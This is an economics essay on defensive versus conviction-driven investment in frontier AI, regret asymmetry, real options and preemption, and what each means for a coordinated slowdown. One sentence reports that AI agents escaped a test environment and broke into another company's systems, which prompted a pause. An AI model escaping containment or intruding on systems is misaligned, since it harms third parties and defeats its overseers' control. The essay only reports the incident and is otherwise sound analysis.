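# Defensive investment in frontier AI and whether it makes a coordinated slowdown easier

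## What does it mean to invest in AI defensively?

Defensive investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is spending that a company makes because its rivals are spending, and would drop if they reliably stopped. How much AI spending is defensive became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. The heads of several competing companies soon voiced support, as the economists Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). One obstacle is that a company that slows down alone may let a rival take the lead. A company that spends mainly out of fear of this might welcome an arrangement that also held its rivals back, while one that would build the technology anyway might not.

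### Who pays for frontier AI

A frontier firm trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, or pays for their training. Some frontier firms are also incumbents, with a large existing business that a new technology could take away. Google earns most of its money from advertising, much of it beside search results, and people who ask a chatbot their questions instead may never see those advertisements. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have older businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, began as AI laboratories and have no comparable business to lose.

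Both sorts of firm have to spend heavily long before they earn a return. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that training a frontier model takes advanced processors, large datasets, specialised staff, electricity and cloud infrastructure, and that the developer bears the cost before anyone knows the model's commercial value. A firm can't buy most of this at short notice. Chips are useless without a building and a power supply, and CoStar, a property data company, reported that some regions were struggling to provide the power and land. Microsoft alone added a gigawatt of data-centre power in a single quarter, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

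So firms commit themselves years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the largest technology companies' spending, reports that Meta owns a fifth of two data-centre projects in Texas and Louisiana and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026. About 65% of its recent infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to forty years.

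Accountants call spending on long-lived assets like these capital expenditure, or capex. For 2026 Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The market research firm TrendForce puts capex by nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. ("Hyperscalers" are the largest cloud companies.) Over the year to September the four American companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell by 70% to about $62 billion, on Fitzgerald's figures. Meta has told investors to expect slower returns from AI than from its established business, according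 to EconoTimes's *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026).

These totals overstate what goes into frontier models. Most of Amazon's capex is for AWS, which rents computing to other businesses, and a data centre that trains a model one month can serve ordinary customers the next. The totals also obscure some of the labs' spending, because labs often build through partners and the spending can appear in the partners' accounts. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, is a joint effort with the software company Oracle and the investor SoftBank, and S&P Global (2025) expected it to raise Oracle's capex.

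### The two-part test

Economists usually define a firm's incentive to innovate as the profit it can earn if it invests in research and development, minus the profit it would earn if it did not (Gilbert 2006, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*). To tell whether an investment is defensive, we can calculate this difference twice, first assuming that rivals invest and then assuming that they reliably do not. The investment is defensive if the firm would make it only in the first case. It is conviction-driven if the firm would make it in both cases, because it expects enough from the technology itself to justify investing.

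Suppose, for example, that an incumbent earns 100 a year from its existing business and that building a frontier model costs 30. If only the incumbent builds one, it gains 20 in new revenue and earns 90 after paying for the model. If only its rivals build, they take most of its customers and it earns 40. If everyone builds, it keeps most of its customers and earns 65 after paying for the model.

| | Rivals do not build | Rivals build |
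|---|---|---|
| **The incumbent builds** | 90 | 65 |
| **The incumbent stays out** | 100 | 40 |

The incumbent is a defensive investor because it gains from building only if its rivals build. If they do, building raises its earnings from 40 to 65, and if they don't, building lowers its earnings from 100 to 90. It would earn more if nobody built (100) than if everyone did (65).

Suppose a new laboratory has no older business, so it earns nothing if it stays out, whatever its rivals do. It earns 50 if it builds alone and 15 if it builds alongside others. It invests either way, so it is conviction-driven. Rivals make investing less attractive to it, whereas the incumbent invested only because it had rivals.

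A similar distinction appears in earlier work on the economics of patent races. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, showed that the outcome of technological competition between two firms depends on the relative strength of two forces, which they call the profit incentive and the competitive threat. The incumbent in the table faces a competitive threat but has no profit incentive to build.

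Two other pairs of answers are possible. A firm that answers no to both questions stays out, and a firm that answers no and then yes would enter an empty field but not a crowded one. Neither pair helps much to explain a spending race.

The word "reliably" matters in the second question because a firm that has only heard that its rivals are holding back may keep spending in case they are building in private. Anyone who calls a firm defensive should also be able to say which rivals would have to stop. An American company might drop a project if every developer in the world dropped theirs, but continue if only the American ones did, because a Chinese competitor would still be at work.

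### Why the second answer is hard to know

Rivals have been investing heavily for years, so the first answer can be observed by looking at which firms joined in. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) dates the change to 2023, when Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sharply increased their spending on data centres, servers and chips. Apple did not make a comparable increase, though it is as large as any of them.

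The second answer is counterfactual, because nobody has seen what Google or OpenAI would decide to build if it could rely on all its competitors to pause. Outsiders have to infer the answer, and the most obvious evidence is weaker than it looks.

Executives' statements don't settle much about whether their companies are investing defensively. In 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and its parent company Alphabet, called the risk of underinvesting far greater than the risk of overinvesting, NBC DFW reported. His remark may reflect fear of rivals, but someone who expected AI to be enormously profitable would also regret spending too little on it, even without competitors. By April 2026 Alphabet's finance chief was telling analysts that strong results "reinforce our conviction to invest", according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*. Executives have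 good reason to emphasize opportunity on earnings calls, though, because shareholders would rather fund an opportunity than a defense against rivals.

Statements from the labs are just as hard to interpret. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic describes its work as a calculated bet: if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. This reason depends on rivals, even though many people would call Anthropic a believer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives both motives. He writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Only the first reason would still apply if no other company were building AI.

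The amount a firm spends is no better a guide to whether it is investing defensively. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) presents a model in which the returns to an AI system's skill rise so steeply that, over a wide range of cases, firms invest as much as they can and have an incentive to overinvest "just to stay ahead of the competition". The model illustrates that a firm with no old business to protect can also spend defensively, to guard a lead. But returns that steep would tempt a lone developer to spend heavily too. A company at the limit of its finances could be driven by fear of its rivals or by confidence in the returns, and its capital spending would look much the same.

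A firm's motives can also be mixed. The venture capitalist David Cahn wrote in 2024 that the big cloud companies see AI as "both a threat and an opportunity", and the two-part test handles such cases only crudely. If a model built alone would bring the incumbent in the table 40 instead of 20, the firm would earn 110 by building alone, 10 more than by staying out. It would then answer yes to both questions and count as conviction-driven, even though its gain from building would be 25 if rivals built and only 10 if they didn't. Real firms also choose how much to spend and how soon. A company that would halve its AI budget if its competitors reliably cut theirs is not defensive by the strict test, but that possible cut matters to anyone negotiating a slowdown. The two categories are best treated as the ends of a range.

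### What counts as a slowdown

People who talk about slowing AI often have quite different arrangements in mind, and a firm could welcome one of them and fight another.

Slowdowns differ first in who is bound and by what. A firm can slow down unilaterally, as OpenAI did when it paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A firm can also slow down on condition that others do the same. Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of restraint, in which each firm holds back because it expects that abandoning restraint would set off a race. The firms need no contract, but each has to see what the other is doing, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can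 hide their internal progress until they deploy it.

Firms might instead sign an agreement. In September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for all frontier laboratories to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. However, a joint agreement does not necessarily slow development. Later that month six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

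Lastly, a government can impose a slowdown by law. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing, backed by a government power to block models. Governments already have some means to hold models back. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that year to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of one of its own after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

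Slowdowns also differ in degree. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose a speed from zero, which they call pausing, to one, which they call racing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so if all firms pause together, each keeps the capability it had and whoever was ahead stays ahead. "Pacing", the favoured word of 2026, means a speed above zero but low enough for safety work to keep up. Someone can support pacing and oppose a pause. Amodei (2026), for example, proposes speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

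Proposals for a slowdown also differ in which activity they would restrict. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit, called in an open letter for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The AI company employees who signed the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" were more concerned with AI systems that carry out AI research. They asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace "automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi reads this as a request to prepare for a slowdown rather than begin one. Mandatory testing with a power to block models can restrict a third activity, release to the public.

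The choice among these matters to a defensive investor. A limit on training stops rivals from getting further ahead, and a firm can still use its chips to serve customers with its existing models. But if only release is limited, rivals can keep building in private, and a firm that feared them before would still have about as much reason to fear them.

### The hypothesis

If a firm spends on AI because its rivals do, an arrangement that reliably holds those rivals back removes its reason for spending. The firm should then accept a coordinated slowdown and keep the money. A firm that invests out of conviction should resist, because it would be giving up something it wants for its own sake. By this reasoning, the more AI investment is driven by fear of rivals, the easier it should be to slow down.

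This hypothesis could fail in several ways. It requires firms that really are defensive and can trust their rivals to show restraint. It also assumes that a firm would be content with its position when everyone stops, which a company in fourth place may not be. And it assumes that people who believe in the technology also want to develop it quickly. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, about as strong a statement of belief as any from the industry, yet he also proposed the slowdown. Someone who expects great benefits from AI, and thinks a disaster on the way would destroy those benefits, has a reason to slow down that has nothing to do with fear of competitors.

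## Why do executives say that spending too little is the greater risk?

Executives who fund frontier AI often defend their budgets by claiming that having too few data centres would cost their company far more than building too many. This claim, called regret asymmetry, is the most common public argument for spending that looks excessive.

### What the executives have said

In July 2024 the Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked Alphabet's executives what return they expected on their AI spending. According to Sherwood News, he worried that AI might go from "underbuilt" in 2023 to overbuilt in 2025. Sundar Pichai replied that underinvesting was the "dramatically greater" risk. He said that even if Alphabet did build too much, the infrastructure would be "widely useful for us".

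Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument that week. According to NBC DFW, he saw a "meaningful chance" that many companies were overbuilding and would end up spending billions more than they had to. He still thought the spending was rational, because a company that fell behind would be "out of position" for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The venture capitalist David Cahn took both men's remarks as proof that "game theory and FOMO" (fear of missing out), not revenue, were driving the spending. Cahn had calculated that the industry needed $600 billion of AI revenue a year to justify what it had already spent on chips and data centres.

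By September 2025, the amount Zuckerberg thought might be wasted had grown from billions to "a couple hundred billion". Misspending that much would be "very unfortunate", he said, but "the risk is higher on the other side". *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) gives his example of a company that builds as if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms human intelligence, were five years away. If superintelligence were possible in three years, that company would be out of position. Zuckerberg also called a collapse of the AI boom "definitely a possibility" and pointed to the railway and dot-com bubbles. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had warned of a bubble too, though he was mainly concerned about investors' enthusiasm and the prices of some AI startups. Zuckerberg's warning is consistent with regret asymmetry, because he wanted to spend the money even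 though he thought he might waste it.

A month later, he said on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) that the company would "aggressively front-load" its building to be ready for the most optimistic forecasts. He told analysts, "We want to make sure we're not underinvesting," which Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) quoted.

In 2026 the argument shifted to a shortage of capacity. When an analyst asked Pichai in February what kept him up at night, he named computing capacity and the shortages of power, land and supplies that limited it. He wanted to "get our investments right for the long term" and expected to be short of capacity all year (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet plans to double capex spending to a possible $185 billion*). In July Alphabet raised its spending forecast again and said that demand was still outpacing its investment,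 The Decoder reported. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the industry "has underbuilt historically for the wave of AI adoption". On the same call, Zuckerberg called AI "a big bet across the industry" but expected the companies that made it to "feel very good over time". Meta's capex in the following quarter was nearly double that of a year earlier (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

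In 2024 the executives admitted that they might be overbuilding and excused it, but in 2026 they mostly denied that they had overbuilt. If they are right about the shortage, Sandler's worry was misplaced and erring towards more building has worked out so far. But regret asymmetry is a claim about the relative size of two losses, so a shortage is weak evidence for it. Some of the demand also comes from the race itself. Meta builds its own data centres and also rents capacity, partly to train models that can compete with its rivals'. If every developer trained less, the shortage would shrink.

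### The break-even probability

We can make the executives' argument precise with a simple model. A company has to decide now whether to build for the early arrival of a technology. If it builds and the technology comes late, it loses C_over, the cost of needless building. If it holds back and the technology comes early, it loses C_under, the cost of being late. Let p be the probability of early arrival. Building then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_under. Building is the cheaper choice on average when

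p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

This example uses Zuckerberg's couple of hundred billion dollars as C_over. He didn't put a figure on being late, so the $2 trillion used for C_under is purely illustrative. The break-even probability of early arrival is 200 / 2,200, or about 9%. A company that sees a 10% chance of early arrival expects to lose $180 billion by building and $200 billion by holding back, so it should build. If it sees a 5% chance, it expects to lose $190 billion by building and $100 billion by holding back, so it should wait.

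Under this model, Zuckerberg can call a collapse possible and spend anyway without contradicting himself. With these figures, building is the right choice even for a company that is 90% sure it will waste the money.

It is also an argument that suits rich companies. Averages are a reasonable guide for a firm that can survive the bad outcome, and Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2025 that Meta's survival did not depend on AI. He contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to keep raising money and depended on economic conditions outside their control. If a laboratory would go bankrupt after wasting $200 billion, its C_over is more than $200 billion, because it also loses everything it could have earned afterwards. (Its C_under may be larger too, since it has no other business to fall back on.)

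### Deciding without probabilities

Nobody has a very reliable estimate of the probability that superintelligence will arrive in three years rather than five. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a rule for choosing without probabilities, now known as minimax regret. The regret of a choice in a given outcome is how much less it yields than the best choice for that outcome would have. The decision-maker finds the largest regret each choice could bring, then picks the choice for which it is smallest.

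| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build now** | 0 | $200 billion | $200 billion |
| **Hold back** | $2 trillion | 0 | $2 trillion |

Under Savage's rule, which minimises the largest regret, the company in this table builds. It would do so whenever C_under was larger than C_over, whether the chance of early arrival was 50% or one in a million. At a 1% chance, building has an expected cost of $198 billion and holding back has an expected cost of $20 billion, so the break-even rule favours holding back while Savage's rule still favours building.

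When Pichai calls the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater", he could be using either rule. If by "risk" he means the size of the loss, his reasoning is close to minimax regret. If he means the loss weighted by its probability, he needs some view of how likely the loss is, which he didn't give.

I would not want to defend minimax regret as a rule for capital budgets, and neither, probably, would most finance chiefs.

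A company that compared possible losses without considering their probabilities would have to pay $200 billion to guard against any disaster that would cost it more than that, however unlikely. Executives also have some evidence about probabilities. On Meta's October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more. Such a forecast is vague, but it is enough to tell a 30% chance from a 1% chance.

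### What spare capacity is worth

C_over depends on what a company can do with data centres it built too soon. Zuckerberg said Meta could use spare computing capacity for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which could profitably use much more of it. Meta could also sell capacity to other companies, which were asking for it almost every week. In the "very worst case", Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take "some loss and depreciation" and build less until it needed all its capacity. By July 2026, he said, outsiders were offering Meta significantly more for its computing than it had paid.

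If Meta could recover half of a wasted $200 billion in these ways, C_over would be $100 billion and the break-even probability would fall below 5%.

Those offers came during a shortage, but C_over is the loss in a glut. If demand for AI disappoints, the other large companies will also have spare computing capacity, and they will all be trying to sell it at once. Using the capacity for Meta's own advertising is a safer fallback because it doesn't need a buyer, though each extra chip presumably improves the advertisements by less than the one before. Zuckerberg's historical examples are not very reassuring. By his own account, the companies that failed in past bubbles left valuable assets behind, but those assets mainly benefit whoever acquires them.

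A company can also lower C_over by delaying purchases of whatever loses value fastest, and waiting can have value in itself. A server that sits idle for two years of a six-year life has lost a third of that life, while a building that lasts for decades has lost a much smaller share. Li told analysts that for 2028 and beyond, Meta was securing land and power and would decide about chips later.

Overbuilding would also hurt more now than a year or two ago. Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion at the end of September 2025 to $83.7 billion nine months later. Its free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to MarketWatch's *Why Alphabet's stock could see its worst drop in years* (2026). Zuckerberg listed too much debt among the causes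 of earlier collapses, Lazarus reports.

### What the money buys

A company that builds in time may still suffer some of the loss from being late, which the break-even formula assumes it avoids entirely. Google, for example, had one of the largest budgets in the industry but did not lead in everything. In July 2026, analysts asked Pichai why the next Gemini model was delayed and whether Google had ceded the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic. He insisted that it had not, but conceded that Google had to catch up on coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*.

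Suppose building in time has only a 50% chance of keeping a company in position, and the investment is wasted if it doesn't. The break-even probability of early arrival then doubles, from 9% to 18%. The risk of failure matters more if the best company at each AI capability gets a large part of the value, as Zuckerberg expects. Having enough data centres but the second-best model might then not be worth much.

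A bigger problem is that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending, because it compares building with not building, while companies choose how much to build. Operations researchers have long studied a similar choice faced by a newspaper seller, who loses money on each unsold copy but misses sales by stocking too few. A sensible seller keeps adding copies until the next one is no longer likely enough to sell.

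The same reasoning applies to data centres. If the first $150 billion of building would prevent $1.9 trillion of the $2 trillion loss, and the last $50 billion would prevent the remaining $100 billion, the break-even probability is about 7% for the first part and 33% for the last. A company that sees a 15% chance of early arrival should therefore spend only the first $150 billion. But if its executives compare spending the full $200 billion with spending nothing, the whole budget will seem justified, because the break-even probability for the full amount is about 9%.

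Zuckerberg's example is better than this because he compares building for arrival in three years with building for arrival in five. But he doesn't explain what a company would lose by building for arrival in four.

Executives can also set C_under, the loss from spending too little, as high as they like. Zuckerberg, for example, expects AI to be the most important technology in history for creating new products and value. If being late would cost $20 trillion, then a 9% chance of early arrival is enough to justify risking $2 trillion in wasted spending. Regret asymmetry therefore sets no limit on spending unless someone commits to a figure for that loss.

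### Losses that fall on other people

The formula so far counts only the company's own losses. When a boom collapses, other people lose money too. According to Lazarus, dot-com companies' shares lost more than $5 trillion in value. Faster AI development could also harm people who own no shares, if it leaves less time to make the systems safe.

If building imposes an expected cost E on outsiders whether the technology comes early or late, the break-even probability for society is (C_over + E) / (C_over + C_under). With E at $300 billion, it rises from 9% to about 23%. Outsiders may also benefit from faster building, for instance through earlier medical advances. If those benefits exceed the harms, E is negative and society should want more building than the company does.

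C_under is also different for society than for a company. If Meta is late and its customers move to Google, Meta's loss is largely Google's gain. A company has good reason to count lost customers at full value, but a government deciding whether to encourage the spending does not.

An advocate of a slowdown can use regret asymmetry to argue the opposite. If the two possible mistakes are slowing down needlessly, which delays some benefits, and going too fast, which might cause an irreversible catastrophe, then going too fast carries the larger regret. Savage's minimax regret rule then favours slowing down. Pichai and the advocate could both apply the rule correctly and still disagree about what to do, because they have listed different losses.

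### What changes if rivals hold back

The loss from being late also depends on what rivals do, and this matters most for a coordinated slowdown. Part of the loss comes from rivals taking customers. The rest is profit that the company would have earned from the technology even without rivals, but now earns later or not at all. If an agreement reliably holds rivals back, only the second part remains. With C_over still at $200 billion, the break-even probability changes as follows.

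| Loss from being late that remains if rivals hold back | The company should build if the chance of early arrival is above |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion (rivals make no difference) | 9% |
| $1 trillion | 17% |
| $100 billion | 67% |
| Nothing | Never |

The top row describes an investor driven purely by conviction, and the last row describes a purely defensive one. Both could truthfully say today that underinvesting is the greater risk.

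Meta's statements suggest that it falls somewhere in between. Li said the company's reach should let it offer valuable AI products whether or not its models were at the frontier, though frontier models would open up new markets. Meta would therefore want some of its data centres even if nobody were racing, but it is harder to tell how much of its training it would still want.

This result is especially sharp under minimax regret, because one outcome can decide the choice. The incumbent in the earlier example earns 90 if it builds alone, 65 if everyone builds, 100 if nobody builds and 40 if only its rivals build. If rivals build, staying out brings a regret of 25, the difference between 65 and 40. If they don't, building brings a regret of 10, the difference between 100 and 90. Building has the smaller maximum regret, so the incumbent builds. If an agreement makes it impossible for rivals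 to build, staying out no longer carries any regret, and the incumbent stays out even though its costs and its opinion of AI haven't changed.

Real agreements are never that reliable, so an incumbent's response depends on which rule it uses. If it weighs probabilities, it would stay out as long as it put the chance of rivals building below 10 / 35, or about 29%. An agreement with imperfect inspections might bring the chance that low. If it minimises its largest regret, it would keep building as long as cheating was possible at all, and no inspections could rule that out.

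## When does uncertainty favour waiting, and what does rivalry do to that?

The break-even formula compares building now with holding back, but a company that holds back can often build later, once it knows more. Economists call the right, but not the obligation, to invest later a real option, by analogy with a financial option to buy shares at a fixed price. A company that builds today gives up that right, so a project can be profitable and still worth postponing. However, rivals may take the opportunity while the company waits.

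### A firm with no rivals

Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data centre and can't get the money back once it has built it. The data centre will bring in either $18 billion or $6 billion over its life, with equal probability, and the company will find out which in a year. If it builds now, it expects a profit of $2 billion. If it waits, it will build only in the good case, so it has a 50% chance of an $8 billion profit, which is worth about $3.8 billion today at 4% interest. It should wait unless the delay would cost it more than about $1.8 billion in lost business.

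The standard rule is to approve any investment with a positive net present value (NPV), which is today's value of a project's expected income minus its cost. A company using that rule would build this data centre at once, because the project's NPV is $2 billion.

News about a real project arrives continuously rather than on one date. McDonald and Siegel derived a rule for this case in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularised it in their textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Let I be the cost of a project, V today's value of the income it would bring, and r the interest rate. V moves up and down at random, much as a share price does, and its volatility σ measures how much it typically changes in a year. The payout rate δ is the income the firm misses each year by not having the project yet, as a fraction of V.

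The firm needs to find V*, the value at which it should stop waiting. This takes three steps.

1. While the firm waits, its option pays no income, so the option is worth holding only if its value grows by r a year on average. The option must also be worthless if V falls to zero. Its value then has the form A × V^b, where A is a constant and b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).
2. At V* the firm exchanges the option for a project worth V* − I after costs. The two must have the same value there, so A × V*^b = V* − I.
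3. They must also rise at the same rate as V rises, or the firm could gain by moving slightly earlier or later. So b × A × V*^(b − 1) = 1.

Combining the last two equations gives

V* = I × b / (b − 1)

If both rates are 4%, the formula for b simplifies to 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20%, b is 2 and V* is 2I. At 40%, b is about 1.37 and V* is about 3.7I. A company with no rivals should therefore wait to build the $10 billion data centre until the expected income is worth $20 billion at 20% volatility, or $37 billion at 40%. McDonald and Siegel let the cost vary randomly too, and in their simulations the threshold is also twice the cost for reasonable values.

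Uncertainty can make waiting more valuable than building immediately. At 20% volatility, a data centre with expected income of $12 billion would earn $2 billion if the company built it now, but keeping the option to build it is worth $3.6 billion.

Volatility raises the threshold because a firm that waits can still profit from good news and avoid losses from bad news. A high payout rate, δ, lowers it. Raising δ from 4% to 20% lowers the threshold at 40% volatility from 3.7I to about 1.5I, because each year of waiting then forgoes a fifth of the project's value. Executives who argued in 2026 that they were short of computing capacity were in effect claiming that δ was high.

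### When a rival might get there first

*Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a synthesis of work on the subject, describes two ways a rival's arrival can affect a firm's option to wait. If the firm can foresee the arrival, the effect is like a steady increase in the cost of waiting. If the arrival is random, the firm faces the risk of a sudden drop in profits. Both are reasons to invest earlier.

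Suppose a firm loses the whole opportunity if a rival arrives before it builds, but is safe once it has built. The hazard rate h is the probability per year that the rival arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. A hazard rate of 20% means the rival takes five years to arrive on average. The formula for b stays the same except that 2(r + h)/σ² replaces 2r/σ². With both rates still at 4%, the thresholds are as follows.

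| Hazard rate of a rival's arrival | Threshold at 20% volatility | Threshold at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.0I | 3.7I |
| 10% a year | 1.5I | 2.1I |
| 20% a year | 1.3I | 1.8I |
| 50% a year | 1.2I | 1.5I |

A firm facing even a modest risk of losing the opportunity has much less reason to wait. The first 10 percentage points of that risk reduce the value of waiting more than the next 40 do.

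This calculation treats the rival's move as a chance event, but a real rival is also deciding when to move and is worried about the same thing. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms in this position. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, describes their model as one in which each firm can adopt a new technology whose cost falls over time. The first to adopt earns extra profit until the second adopts, and gains more from adopting than the second does.

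Suppose leading is worth 20 to a firm that adopts in 2027, 30 in 2028, 40 in 2029 and 50 in 2030, while following is always worth 30. A firm that was sure of leading would wait until 2030. But its rival would rather lead in 2029 and get 40 than follow and get 30, so the first firm has to consider moving before that. Each firm has a reason to move before the other until 2028, when leading is worth no more than following. One firm adopts then, and the other waits until its own best date. Moving first in this way is called pre-emption, and here it eliminates the extra profit from leading.

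With more firms, the value of waiting can disappear. In 2002 Steven Grenadier modelled an industry in which firms choose when to add capacity, and found that competition removed most of that value. Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, objected that his solution holds only if firms fix their plans in advance. When firms can react to each other, any of them can invest sooner and take the others' opportunities. They found an equilibrium in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm follows the simple NPV rule. In the data-centre example, the threshold would fall from $37 billion to $10 billion.

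### Why rivals sometimes wait together

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt together at a late date. Neither moves first, because adopting together late is worth at least as much to each firm as leading at the best possible time.

*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) added uncertainty. Two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start researching the same invention, and the first to succeed wins a patent and leaves the other with nothing. The patent's value changes randomly over time. Once started, research succeeds at a constant hazard rate, so the firm that starts first may still lose.

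In this model, when one firm starts work, its rival starts sooner than it otherwise would, because the first firm could now win any day and the rival has less reason to wait. A firm that expects this response may prefer not to start. Weeds compares the two firms to long-distance runners, who mostly stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end.

The following figures show how much the patent must be worth, as a multiple of the cost of research, before a firm starts research. They come from Weeds's formulas if the interest rate is 4%, volatility is 40% and the patent's value has no upward trend. They are higher than the thresholds for data centres partly because research takes years to pay off.

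| | Research succeeds at 10% a year | Research succeeds at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| Two rivals that pre-empt: the first starts | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Two rivals that pre-empt: the second starts | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Two rivals that wait together | 9.0 | Not stable |
| Two cooperating firms: the first starts | 5.5 | 4.5 |

When research succeeds at a rate of 10% a year, two rivals can both wait until the patent is worth nine times the cost, much longer than a single firm would wait. At 20% a year they can't, because a leader would be too likely to win before the other caught up, so one of them starts when the patent is worth only 1.5 times the cost. The switch happens at about 12% a year, so a fairly small change in how quickly firms expect to succeed is enough to make them race instead of wait. Higher volatility makes joint waiting easier to sustain.

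Even at 10%, the firms may not wait. If each expects the other to start first, one of them will start at 2.1. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and considers it somewhat irrational, since both firms would earn more by waiting. Real companies may still do it, particularly if they don't trust each other.

The model has only two firms, and Weeds warns that equilibrium behaviour is more complicated with three or more. Frontier AI has more than two serious developers, and any one of them could end a joint wait by starting.

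### When uncertainty is a reason to invest early

So far, uncertainty has favoured waiting, but it can also favour a small early investment. Suppose a company can pay $3 billion for a first data centre that earns nothing itself but lets the company expand a year later for another $10 billion. Without the first data centre, it can't expand. If the expansion will be worth either $14 billion or $10 billion, with equal probability, the right to expand is worth $2 billion (ignoring interest) and the company should not pay $3 billion for it. If the expansion's value is more uncertain, with equal chances of $20 billion and $4 billion, the average is still $12 billion, but the right to expand is worth $5 billion and the company should build the first data centre.

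An early investment can give a firm the right to expand later, which economists call a growth option. Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti (1998) extended the idea to competing firms. In their model, investing early makes a firm better able to expand, and its rivals may then stay out or leave it more of the market. The firm gains most when demand is high, so greater uncertainty can encourage early investment if this advantage is strong, but favours waiting if it is weak.

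The value of investing early depends mainly on what latecomers would have to pay to expand. If a company without the first data centre could still expand, but for $14 billion instead of $10 billion, that option would be worth $3 billion in the uncertain case. The first data centre would then add only $2 billion, so the company should not build it. If latecomers could expand for the same $10 billion, the early investment would be worthless.

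Growth options make the most sense for things that are slow to obtain and fairly cheap to hold. For 2028 and beyond, Meta plans to secure land and power now and decide about chips later. This keeps open its right to expand while letting it wait for news before making the larger purchase. The argument is less convincing for a whole fleet of chips, because buying the fleet uses the option instead of keeping it open.

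### Which case fits frontier AI?

The theory allows for patience, pre-emption and early stakes. Which one applies to AI depends partly on how much better it is to be first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The leader pays I and gets a share 1 − S of the value V, and the follower gets S. If π is the probability that the AGI is safe, leading and following are equally good when

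V = I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

Developers can wait longer when the prize for being first is smaller. With π set to 1 for simplicity, if the follower gets nothing, someone deploys as soon as the AGI is worth its cost. If the follower gets a quarter of the value, nobody deploys until the AGI is worth twice its cost. If the follower gets 40%, nobody deploys until it is worth five times its cost.

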